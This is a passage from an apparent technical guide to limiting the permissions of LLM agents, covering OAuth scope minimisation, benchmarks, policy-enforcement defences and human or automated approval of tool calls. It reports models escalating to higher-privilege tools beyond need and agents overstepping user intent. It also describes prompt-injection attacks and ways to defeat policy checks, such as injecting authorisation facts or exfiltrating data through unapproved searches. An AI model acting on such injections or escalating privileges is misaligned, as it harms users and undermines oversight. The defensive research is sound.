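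Suppose an agent's plan needs calls *a* and *b*. Scope P permits three calls (*a*, *c* and *d*), and scope Q permits five (*a*, *b*, *e*, *f* and *g*). P is the narrowest scope that permits *a*, and Q is the only one that permits *b*. Taking the narrowest scope for each call selects both, for a total of 8 permitted calls, counting *a* twice.

The solver minimises 3*x*ₚ + 5*x*_Q, subject to *x*ₚ + *x*_Q ≥ 1 for call *a* and *x*_Q ≥ 1 for call *b*. It has to select Q for *b*, and Q also covers *a*, so it leaves P out and the total is 5. The agent can then use five methods. With both scopes it could use seven, although the total would be 8 because *a* is counted twice.

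Double counting can lead to a worse choice. Suppose a plan again needs *a* and *b*. One scope permits *a*, *c* and *d*, another permits *b*, *c* and *d*, and a third permits *a*, *b* and three unrelated methods. The first two together allow only four distinct methods, but the solver counts six because it counts *c* and *d* twice. It would therefore choose the third scope, which allows five.

The cost also weights every method equally, whether it reads a time zone or deletes a calendar. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute another measure, but someone then has to judge how serious each operation is. There may be no single right answer. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines permission tables published by Microsoft and Google. More than one set of scopes qualifies as least privilege for 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which connects programs to Microsoft's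 services, and for 3.2% of Google tasks. The competing sets permit different operations. Ranking scopes by risk level often doesn't settle the choice. For example, Microsoft's scale gives the same level to one grant that reaches 11 endpoints (addresses for particular operations) and another that reaches 355.

### What MiniScope found

Zhu and colleagues used the solver to check connectors available in ChatGPT and Claude in 2025. For each connector, they compared the number of methods its requested scopes permitted with the number permitted by the smallest grant MiniScope found for its advertised tools.

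| Service | ChatGPT: requested | ChatGPT: sufficient | Claude: requested | Claude: sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Google Drive | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Notion | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| Dropbox | 44 | 25 | Not tested | Not tested |

Six of the nine configurations requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors advertised only read access, but their scopes also let them change and delete messages and events. An optional scope let Claude's Drive connector change and delete files. (The paper's table labels the Drive row "Google Storage", but its text discusses Google Drive.)

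The researchers also tested whether a language model could choose the scopes instead. They gave five models the agent's plan and the list of methods that each scope permits. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to match the solver's answer in 17–30% of cases. Two open models, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B, failed to match it in 66–80%. The three proprietary models usually chose enough permissions for the job, so most of their errors granted too much. On tasks that spanned several applications, GPT-5's choices permitted 1.12 times as many methods as MiniScope's on average, and Qwen3's permitted 2.19 times as many. Newer models may do better, but a team that already has the list of scopes gains little by asking a model to choose them.

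MiniScope also adds little delay. Zhu and colleagues report 1–6% overhead compared with an agent without permission checks, although their introduction gives 1–7%. On tasks across several applications, a run took about 5.2 seconds with MiniScope and 4.9 seconds without it. When GPT-5 chose the scopes, the same tasks took 20.5 seconds and cost an extra $0.063 each. These times exclude waiting for the user to approve permissions.

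A language model wrote the requests in these tests from the documentation of ten real applications. One set included a separate request for nearly every method, so a rarely used administrative operation could count as much as reading an email. The error rates show that models struggle with complicated permissions, but not how often ordinary users would encounter these errors. The connector results don't have this problem, because they compare the scopes that real products requested with the tools those products advertised.

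### How the connectors have changed

Both companies have since changed their connectors. In June 2026, TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* described sending an email through ChatGPT after clicking "Allow". In August, Android Authority reported that Claude could now send Gmail messages and manage Drive files. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can also forward emails and share Drive files or move them to the trash. It asks for approval by default, except in Auto mode.

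Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) explains that ChatGPT requests the Gmail scope gmail.modify, which allows an app to read, write and send mail. The only action this scope blocks is permanently deleting a message without first moving it to the trash. The Google Calendar scope ChatGPT requests also covers more than reading events, but its access to Google Contacts is read-only.

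The 2025 counts therefore no longer describe these products. The gap between what ChatGPT's Gmail connector can do and what it advertises has probably narrowed, but partly because the connector now does more. Its permissions may suit a general assistant that sends mail but still be much too broad for a feature that only summarises mail. MiniScope's "sufficient" figure in the connector test is the minimum for everything a connector offers, which can be far more than one feature needs.

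OpenAI says ChatGPT requests the Google scopes needed for the actions that a workspace has enabled, so an administrator can disable sending before staff connect their accounts. Administrators have to use Google Workspace to manage permissions that users have already granted. Individual users have less choice, because ChatGPT may reject the connection if they leave out a permission when connecting a Google app. OpenAI tells them to try again and choose "Select all".

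### Misuse within a granted scope

MiniScope can detect an attack that needs a new permission. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user who has granted read-only access asks the agent to reply to an invitation. The invitation contains an instruction to delete the email afterwards. The agent's new plan includes deletion, so MiniScope asks the user for broader access, and the user can refuse.

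If the user has already granted that access, MiniScope will not ask again. Zhu and colleagues state that it does not guarantee protection against attacks that stay within the granted scopes, whether they add another permitted call or change the arguments of a planned one. For example, an agent allowed to send a reply to a friend can use the same permission to send private messages to an attacker. MiniScope will attach the user's credential because the scope allows sending.

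The researchers suggest a stricter version that would take the recipient from the plan and limit a Slack permission to that person or channel. They left it optional because users who must approve every such detail may start approving requests without reading them. A feature with one stated job can often avoid those extra prompts because its developers can hard-code the recipient, as the shop does.

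## Can the tool set be narrowed while the agent works?

The online shop can fix its assistant's permissions in advance because every ticket needs the same four operations. A general mail assistant is harder to limit because some requests only require reading mail and others require sending it. If its permissions cover everything users might ask for, the assistant can send mail even while it summarises a stranger's email. Its developers can rely on the model not to use the sending tool unnecessarily, or they can have software change the assistant's permissions for each request, or even each step.

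### Do models choose the less powerful tool?

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents use more powerful tools than they need. Each of its 544 scenarios contains a user's request and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each of the six tools can complete the task alone, so an agent that picks a higher-privilege tool can't have needed it.

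In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student who has met every requirement. The agent can submit an ordinary enrolment or use an administrator's tool that skips the checks. The first call to each lower-privilege tool fails with a temporary error, such as "service unavailable", and a second call succeeds. The higher-privilege tools work the first time. Yang and colleagues count a scenario against the agent if it uses a higher-privilege tool while it has a lower-privilege one left to try.

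Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, both small models. Model size doesn't fully explain these rates, because the far larger Qwen3.5-397B did it in about a third of scenarios. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Agents used higher-privilege tools much more often after tool errors. GPT-5.2 went straight to a higher-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated failures make agents less confident in the lower-privilege tools. Real services fail too, so an agent that behaves well in a demonstration may use an administrator's tool when the ordinary one is down.

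The researchers found that adding instructions to prefer minimal privileges and to retry before escalating helped three small Qwen models, but less so once tools had started failing. General safety training didn't reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. Training Ministral-8B to refuse harmful requests cut its score on a test of harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but cut its rate of over-privileged tool use only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The same training raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of over-privileged tool use from 50.4% to 60.7%.

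Training aimed directly at the habit worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with little loss on general tests. In both the training scenarios and the benchmark, a tool fails once and then works, so the model may partly have learned to retry. Even at 27%, a team couldn't rely on the model's behavior as a security control.

ToolPrivBench measures how models respond to honest requests and ordinary faults. It has no attacker, so its rates don't directly measure prompt-injection risk. They do suggest that an attacker might push an agent towards a broader tool by making a narrow one fail, or by planting text that looks like an error message.

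### Checking every call

A policy check applies the same rules whatever call the model proposes. If no rule permits that tool with those arguments, the code refuses the call and returns an error to the model, which can then continue with the rest of the task.

Surapani and colleagues connect this to complete mediation, an old security principle that a system should check every access when it happens. A broad credential issued at the start of a session breaks this principle, because the system decides once and then allows everything the credential covers. In their review of agent authorisation, they list run-time enforcement among the main remaining gaps.

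Checking a call against a rule is easy, but writing rules for a request that nobody has seen yet is much harder. Researchers have proposed several ways to produce suitable rules when they are needed.

### Hiding tools until a step needs them

One approach changes the list of tools the model receives. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, call their version Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG). Developers first describe what each tool needs, what it produces and how risky it is. A risky tool also needs an authorisation, which is a fact that must be established before the agent may see the tool. For `send_email`, that fact is that the recipient has been confirmed. Before each step, RACG then does the following:

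1. It compares what the agent has so far with the goal of the task.
2. It finds the lowest-scoring sequence of tools that leads from one to the other.
3. It shows the model only the next tool in that sequence.
4. If that tool is risky and its authorisation is missing, RACG shows a tool that can obtain the authorisation instead.
5. If no tool can obtain it, RACG stops and asks for help from outside.

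The score of a sequence π is

score(π) = Σ *c*ᵢ + λ Σ risk(ρᵢ)

where *c*ᵢ is the cost of each step, which Iyer and Babu set to 1, and ρᵢ is the tool's risk level. The risk value is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk one and 4 for a high-risk one. The number λ expresses how strongly the team wants to avoid risk. At the default of λ = 2, a single step with a high-risk tool scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the search prefers any low-risk route of up to eight steps.

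Setting λ too low makes the agent less useful without making it less safe. At λ = 0.5, the same step scores only 3, and the search kept choosing risky shortcuts. The agent was not authorised to use them, so RACG hid the tools, and half of the tasks that needed an authorisation failed.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of Dana's email about the budget, and the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the thread to an outside address. RACG first shows the agent a tool for searching mail, then one for reading the email. Once the agent reads the email, the attacker's text is in the model's context. RACG then shows only `summarize_email`, the next tool needed for the summary. The agent has no send or delete tool at this step, however the injection is worded.

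This holds only if the surrounding software also refuses calls to hidden tools, and the injection can still distort the summary itself.

Iyer and Babu tested RACG on RiskGate, a benchmark they built with 100 tools. They first used a simple program in place of a language model, and it followed every injection if the tool involved was available to it. Every injection succeeded when all the tools were visible, but none succeeded with RACG, and the program completed all of its normal tasks in both cases. An older filter that hides unnecessary tools but ignores risk let 25% of the injections through.

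The researchers then repeated the comparison between the two filters with seven language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon. The result for every model was 25% with the older filter and 0% with RACG. The test probably doesn't measure the models' behaviour, since such different models would be unlikely to agree so exactly. The 25% comes from the benchmark's design, in which a quarter of the safety tasks offer a risky shortcut. Iyer and Babu acknowledge this and say the most important remaining work is to test on an independent benchmark.

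RACG relies on correct tool descriptions and genuine authorisations. When the researchers let injected text set the authorisation facts, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 25%, the same as with the older filter. A fact such as "recipient confirmed" must therefore come from the user or a verified record, never from the body of an email.

Yang and colleagues cite other recent work that restricts an agent's tools with controls outside the model, including AgenTRIM, a 2026 system by Betser and colleagues.

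### Deriving permissions from the request

RACG needs to know the goal and the possible routes to it. Some requests don't reveal either until the agent has started reading. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the rules and revise them as the task unfolds. Their example is a user who asks the agent to do whatever Alice's email "TODOs for the week" says. Progent handles it as follows:

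1. From the request alone, the model writes a policy that allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules that allow reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting messages.
3. A solver, which is a program that compares sets of rules by logic, finds that the new policy allows more calls than the old one. The change therefore needs approval.
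4. The agent looks up the Slack name, and the model proposes to allow posts only to that name. This policy allows fewer calls, so it takes effect immediately.
5. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. If this fools the model into proposing a rule that allows sending email, the solver detects the expansion and the approver can refuse it.

The agent's attempt to forward the inbox then fails because no rule covers it, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

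Progent relies on the first policy being right and on good decisions about expanding it. A team can send each proposed expansion to a person, refuse them all or approve them all. Refusing them all would stop the agent from completing Alice's list, while approving them all would let the attack through whenever it fooled the policy-writing model. The choice is difficult because Alice's legitimate request for more tools and the attacker's request both arrive as text in an email.

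*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a 2026 paper that reviews Progent, warns that hostile tool results could cause Progent to loosen its rules when it updates them. Requiring approval for updates prevents this only to the extent that the approver catches the bad ones. The paper also notes that people make mistakes when writing policies by hand, and that Progent doesn't cover attacks on the text of the agent's answer.

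Letting reductions take effect automatically has another weakness. Without approval, Progent only lets permissions shrink, but the smaller set could still serve an attacker. If the policy allows posts to anyone on Slack, text that gives a false Slack name for the user could lead the model to allow posts only to the attacker. The solver would accept this change because the new policy allows fewer calls than the old one.

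*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, which moves the decision about which calls to allow to the services that carry them out. An OAuth scope can permit bank transfers but can't limit them to a single $100 payment to Bob, and MiniScope doesn't solve this problem. Under PAuth, each service receives the user's task and uses its own language model to work out which calls to expect.

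Their example is the task "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". Chase works out that it should receive one request, for a payment to Citi of a quarter of the Citi balance. Citi digitally signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter the figure on the way. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. If the agent asks for $101 or names another recipient, the request doesn't match and the user has to decide whether to allow it.

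PAuth doesn't require trust in the agent, but it relies on each service's model to translate the task correctly, each service to report its own data accurately, and the user to review the task before submitting it. Injected text in a tool result can't change the policy, because the services derive it from the user's words. Deriving the policy this way also limits the kinds of task PAuth suits. Sharma and colleagues assume that the task is unambiguous, and it is hard to see how a service could work out in advance what Alice's to-do list will require.

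In the researchers' tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls, which they constructed themselves by changing amounts, substituting tools or skipping conditions. The tests show that PAuth can block wrong calls, but they don't measure how often an injected agent would propose one. To adopt PAuth, a product team would also need every service its agent uses to support it.

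### When the task needs the attacker's tool

Now suppose the user asks the assistant to reply to Dana's email instead of summarising it. To do this, the assistant searches for the email, reads it, drafts a reply and sends it. RACG has to show `send_email` at the last step, while the attacker's text is still in the context. In RiskGate, reading the email also marks the recipient as confirmed, so opening the malicious message helps unlock the tool the attacker wants.

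Iyer and Babu say that RACG doesn't check a tool's arguments or stop the tool from being misused after legitimate authorisation. An injection could therefore change the recipient or add private messages to the reply.

ToolFence, which Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, designed for such cases, checks where the arguments came from. Their example is a user who asks an agent to pay a bill to the recipient named in a particular file. An injection in some other text gives a different account. The agent calls the payment tool with the right amount in either case, so only the recipient reveals the attack. ToolFence works in four steps:

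1. Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate language model reads the user's request and the approved tool descriptions. It lists the calls the task needs and how often each may run.
2. For each sensitive argument, the list states where the value must come from. This can be the user's request or the output of a particular tool, such as the one that reads the bill.
3. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code compares the arguments with those sources, and checks the order and number of calls.
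4. If the task turns out to need a call that isn't on the list, another language model decides whether to add it. The code then checks the arguments as before.

For the reply to Dana, ToolFence could require that the address come from the sender field of her email and allow only one message. An injected instruction to write to someone else would then fail.

Checking the recipient doesn't help if the attacker sent the email that the user wants to answer, because the attacker is then the correct recipient. An injection only has to make the model include something private in the reply. The team has to limit what the agent can read while it writes to a stranger, as the shop does by binding its tools to one customer.

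ToolFence can also accept a false value from a trusted place. Li and colleagues tested its rules on 285 proposed calls that it should have refused, and it accepted five. All five were from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord", so the number was where the rules required it to be.

In the same test, checking only the tool's name let through 254 of the 285 calls. Checking the source of each value stopped another 23, and limits on the order and number of calls stopped most of the rest. Li and colleagues had added calls that broke exactly those limits, so the limits would probably help less in practice than they did in the test.

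### Testing these systems on AgentDojo

Several of these projects use AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments for office work, banking, travel booking and Slack messaging. The original paper, *AgentDojo* (2024), describes 97 user tasks and 629 security tests. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might want a summary of unread emails while the attacker wants calendar entries sent to an outside server. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 pairs, probably because the benchmark has grown.

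AgentDojo places the attacker's text where an outsider's text would normally appear, such as in the body of an email or in a file. After each run, ordinary code, rather than a language model, inspects the simulated accounts to check whether the email went out or the money moved, and whether the agent completed the user's task. The original paper describes its attacks and defences as relatively simple.

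Li and colleagues sorted the 629 tests by the tools involved. The attacker needs a tool that the user's task doesn't use in 524 tests and only tools that the task already uses in 85, while the remaining 20 fit neither group. Even a perfect system for hiding unnecessary tools would leave those 85 attacks (about 14% of the total) possible. In the banking environment, the share is 42 of 144, or 29%.

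The table gives results with and without each defence. Tool Filter, a simpler defence, restricts which tools the agent may use but doesn't check their arguments. In AgentLAB, a harder benchmark, the attacker spreads instructions over several emails, files or other records so that the harmful step looks like a natural part of the job. The completion figures come from runs without an attack.

| Defence | Benchmark | Model | Attack success, without → with | Tasks completed, without → with | Did attackers adapt? |
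|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACG | RiskGate | Program that obeys every injection | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% | No, three fixed styles |
| Tool Filter | AgentDojo | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 1.5% | 66.3% → 48.3% | No, six fixed templates |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | No, six fixed templates |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo | Llama3.3-70B | 15.5% → 0% | 59.8% → 57.5% | No, six fixed templates |
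| ToolFence | AgentLAB | Qwen3-max | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% | To another model, but not to ToolFence |
| ToolFence | AgentLAB | Llama3.3-70B | 82.1% → 38.3% | 55.2% → 54.2% | To another model, but not to ToolFence |

Only rows with the same benchmark and model are directly comparable. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, Tool Filter stopped most attacks but lowered the agent's task completion rate by 18 percentage points. ToolFence stopped every attack and lowered the rate by 2 points. Li and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, so an independent replication would be useful.

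Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% while the agent remained about as useful. The undefended agent in their test was almost twice as vulnerable as Qwen3-max was in the ToolFence test. The two tests therefore differed in more than the defence, and their results don't show that Progent is worse than ToolFence. On Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%.

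The zeros on AgentDojo should be treated with caution because the attacks followed fixed templates, and adaptive attacks have already beaten other defences on the same benchmark. Those defences relied on a model, though. ToolFence and RACG use ordinary code for the final comparison, so rewording an attack will not make that code accept an account number from the wrong source.

An attacker would do better to target the models that write or extend the policy. In the AgentLAB benchmark, attackers succeeded against ToolFence in 29% to 38% of cases, although they hadn't prepared for it. Li and colleagues explain that instructions spread over several records can make a harmful action look like a necessary part of the task, and the model that reviews missing permissions may then approve too much.

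### Refused calls, delays and the work of writing policies

A policy that is too tight blocks calls the user needs. Li and colleagues measured this by removing the step that lets ToolFence add missing permissions. On Agent Security Bench with Llama3.3-70B, the agent then completed 35.8% of tasks while under attack, compared with 44.3% for the full system and 40.1% with no defence. When they instead removed the checks on where arguments came from, completion barely changed, but attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%.

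ToolFence accepted all 227 legitimate calls in the test of its rules. This result is encouraging but probably too favorable, because the researchers had added legitimate calls to match the ones they wanted it to refuse, and they excluded 39 that they attributed to model errors. Agents using ToolFence completed slightly fewer tasks on every benchmark, which is a more realistic sign of how much it hinders legitimate work. For Progent, Shi and colleagues report that 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. If the system had refused those updates automatically instead of asking a person, some of the tasks would have failed.

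These systems also add delay. In 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max, a task took an average of 6.3 seconds without a defence, 10.3 seconds with ToolFence and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL. ToolFence is faster mainly because ordinary code approves expected calls and a model reviews only the exceptions. On Agent Security Bench, tasks took 1.8 times as long with ToolFence as with no defence. When Li and colleagues had a model review every call instead, tasks took 3.6 times as long as with no defence, and slightly more attacks succeeded than with ToolFence.

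In the tests with language models, RACG used about 17% more tokens than the older filter, partly because it sometimes adds a step to obtain authorisation. Both filters save far more tokens than that by not sending the model all 100 tool descriptions at every step.

These figures don't include the work of writing policies. For RACG, someone has to describe every tool and judge its risk. Two people labelled the tools in RiskGate and took the higher risk label whenever they disagreed. One disagreement was over a tool for updating calendar events, which sounds harmless but could move a legal deadline. A label that is too low can expose a dangerous tool, and the team has to revisit the labels whenever a connector changes.

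Progent and ToolFence use a language model for much of the work, which saves time, but a team would need to test the policies it writes on typical requests and look for rules that are too broad as well as for refused calls. ToolFence also needs a set of approved tool descriptions that outsiders can't alter, since a malicious MCP server could otherwise describe a dangerous tool as harmless.

A team can often narrow the tool set with much simpler code, because the product's interface already shows what the user is doing. If a mail assistant has separate "Summarise" and "Reply" buttons, "Summarise" can load only the reading tools. "Reply" can load a reply tool that copies the recipient from the open message, and restrict reading to that conversation. Neither button needs a language model to write a policy. A chat box that accepts any request provides no such signal, so the delay and upkeep of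 a system like Progent or ToolFence are easier to justify there.

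## When should a person approve a tool call?

When software can't tell whether a proposed tool call is safe, it usually asks a person. Progent does this when its policy would expand, and Meta's Rule of Two calls for supervision when a session has all three risky properties. An approval step is easy to build, but it only works if the person reads the request, understands it and sometimes refuses.

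### Four arrangements

Zhu and colleagues sort agent products by how often they ask for approval. The table adds what an attacker can still do once an injection has fooled the model.

| When the person approves | Example from 2025 | What an injection can still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Every call | Claude with a custom MCP server, which showed the function and its arguments each time | Any call whose danger the person misses |
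| High-risk calls only | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which asked before using the network | Any harm possible through low-risk calls, plus any high-risk call the person approves by mistake |
| Once, at connection | Gmail and Slack connectors in ChatGPT and Claude | Any call within the approved permissions, including sending mail if they cover it |
| Never | Custom agents whose developers set the permissions | Anything the agent's tools and credentials allow |

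In all four arrangements, an injection can still distort the agent's answer.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The agents tended either to interrupt users often or to let a language model decide, with little that users could see or control. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no way to set permissions for that browser. Some of these products have changed since.

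Approving every call looks safest in the table. It would be, if people judged the hundredth request as carefully as the first.

### Do people read the requests?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they do object when they see something they can judge. And 62% of them have either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

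Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, though testers who got through more prompts may have been less careful from the start. The testers were also working on an artificial project, so they had less to lose than with their own code. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was promoting an automated alternative.

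Independent research also suggests that people often fail to notice when an agent has been compromised. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave 303 people realistic jobs to do with agents that the researchers had compromised. In one job, a note hidden in a CV skewed the agent's ranking of candidates. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Only 8.6% of people who had seen a disclaimer at the start answered "yes" or "unsure", compared with 20.0% of those who had a constant reminder beside the agent's answers and 25.0% of those whose work was interrupted by an alert when the output was suspicious. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so these differences are rough. Technical professionals did slightly worse than other users under all three kinds of warning. The study didn't test approval prompts, but a person who doesn't notice anything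 unusual has no reason to refuse a tool call.

People often grant standing approvals to avoid repeated prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They warn that users may approve repeatedly out of fatigue, so a product shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference.

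Asking users to write rules in advance may not help either. In an experiment by Yan, summarised by Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The users' own rules blocked less overreach than per-action approval or an automated reviewer did.

### Three simulated months of Gmail

The number of prompts depends partly on how a system groups permissions. To estimate it, Zhu and colleagues had a language model write three months of typical Gmail requests for MiniScope, their system for choosing OAuth scopes. Four simulated users then answered its prompts:

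- One always chose "Always allow".
- One always chose "Allow once".
- One chose "Always allow" only for read-only permissions.
- One was a language model with instructions to consider security.

MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the type of user. That range seems to exclude the first type, who saw only a few prompts at the beginning. Approving one scope covers every method in it, so the language-model user needed a quarter as many confirmations as under a system that asked about each method separately.

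The simulation counted approval prompts without involving real people, so it cannot show whether anyone would have read them. Fewer prompts also give people fewer chances to stop misuse within a granted scope.

### What the approver needs to see

A person can refuse a harmful call only if the harm is visible. OpenAI advises showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, and not merely the name of a familiar service. Suppose an injected email makes the mail assistant try to send out a draft contract. "Allow Gmail?" tells the user almost nothing. A better screen would show:

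- **Your request:** "Summarise this morning's mail."
- **Effect:** send one email with one attachment.
- **Resource:** contract-draft.pdf, from the company's private documents.
- **Destination:** an outside address that appears only in an email received today.

Ordinary software should fill in these lines from the actual call, because if the agent describes its own action, an injection can change the description too. The software should also tie the approval to those exact arguments and ask again if they change.

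Showing the raw command isn't enough for a person to judge what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Sometimes a harmful call looks harmless even when the user sees exactly what it is. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injection in a supplier's note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so the user needs to know where the contents came from.

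The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half the requests were malicious.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's original restriction and full event log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
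| Same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain, because the adjusted difference from the log was 7.9 percentage points and the 95% interval included zero. Neither of the last two screens did better than the other when the violation depended on several earlier steps. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests in the test were attacks, and people will probably be less alert when only one request in a thousand is.

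### Refusing a send does not undo a read

OpenAI warns that requiring approval before sending leaves other ways for data to leak. This warning applies even when the user refuses the send. For example, an assistant might ask for approval only before high-risk calls, and treat reading files and searching the web as low-risk. An injected email tells it to open the payroll file and send the contents to a stranger. The assistant opens the file without asking, then requests permission to send the contents, and the user refuses.

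The salaries are still in the model's context. So is the injected text, which may include an instruction to put a salary into a web search if the email fails. The search needs no approval, so the data would still leak. It could also leak later in a message that the user does approve.

The team can require approval before the agent reads sensitive data, when a refusal can still keep the data out of its context. It can also use Meta's one-way switch to turn off outbound communication, including searches, before the agent opens a sensitive file. After a suspicious request, the safest response is to end the session and start a new one without any text from the old one.

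### Can an organisation staff the approvals?

US officials disagreed about whether a person must always be involved when an agent acts, the government technology news site MeriTalk (2026) reported from a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026. Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to restrict agents' privileges, let them do the work and report back, and monitor them continuously.

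The two positions may be closer than they sound, because a person can be "in the loop" without approving each call. If the policy does mean approving each call, the arithmetic supports Rojas. At 33 seconds each, the median for the best screen above, 1,000 approvals take more than nine hours. If an agency can't spare those hours, its reviewers will approve calls faster, and the experiments suggest that faster approvals are less reliable. Phogat's position is easier to defend for a small number of consequential decisions.

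### Automated reviewers

Some products now give routine decisions to a second model. In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, certain safe actions, such as reading files and editing within the project, run without review. A second model checks the rest. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools returned. Instructions injected into a web page therefore can't reach it directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision. A quick first check flags anything doubtful, and a slower second check reviews the flagged calls. After three blocked calls in a row, or twenty in a session, the user decides.

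The reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, including 800 that a person had approved. People blocked only 6 that the reviewer had allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

Auto mode's reviewer did less well in an earlier Anthropic test on real mistakes, missing 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

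The evidence on injections is harder to interpret. None of the 720 attempts mentioned earlier succeeded against Claude in auto mode, but only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against recent Claude models without a reviewer, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of them. The reviewer made more difference for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automated review.

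OpenAI distinguishes enforced controls, such as a payment limit, from advisory checks, such as a model that recommends escalation. It says advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. Auto mode's reviewer does more than advise, because the software blocks the calls it refuses. But its approvals are still a model's judgement, so it shouldn't be the only protection against those effects either.

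Hossain and colleagues also built an automated check that doesn't use a model. It tracks which data went into each file and blocks calls that break the user's restriction. In 120 malicious runs with one agent, it cut completed violations from 52 to 6, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. The check needs a full record of what the tools did. When part of that record was missing, blocking every uncertain call reduced the completion rate for legitimate tasks to 76.7%.

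### Approval, a narrower tool or no tool

An approval step removes only the share of attacks that people catch. Suppose 200 injections fool an agent into proposing a harmful call. If people catch 13.6% of them, as the paid testers did, about 173 go through. With the best screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues, about 48 would. If the agent has no tool or credential that can cause the harm, none do. This suggests considering approval only after the alternatives:

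1. If the job doesn't need the effect, leave the tool out.
2. If code can limit the tool until its worst permitted result is acceptable, use the narrower tool and don't ask.
3. Otherwise, ask a person, provided that the harm would be visible on the screen, requests are rare enough to read carefully, and refusal would still prevent the harm.
4. If any of those conditions fails, leave the tool out and have a person do that step.

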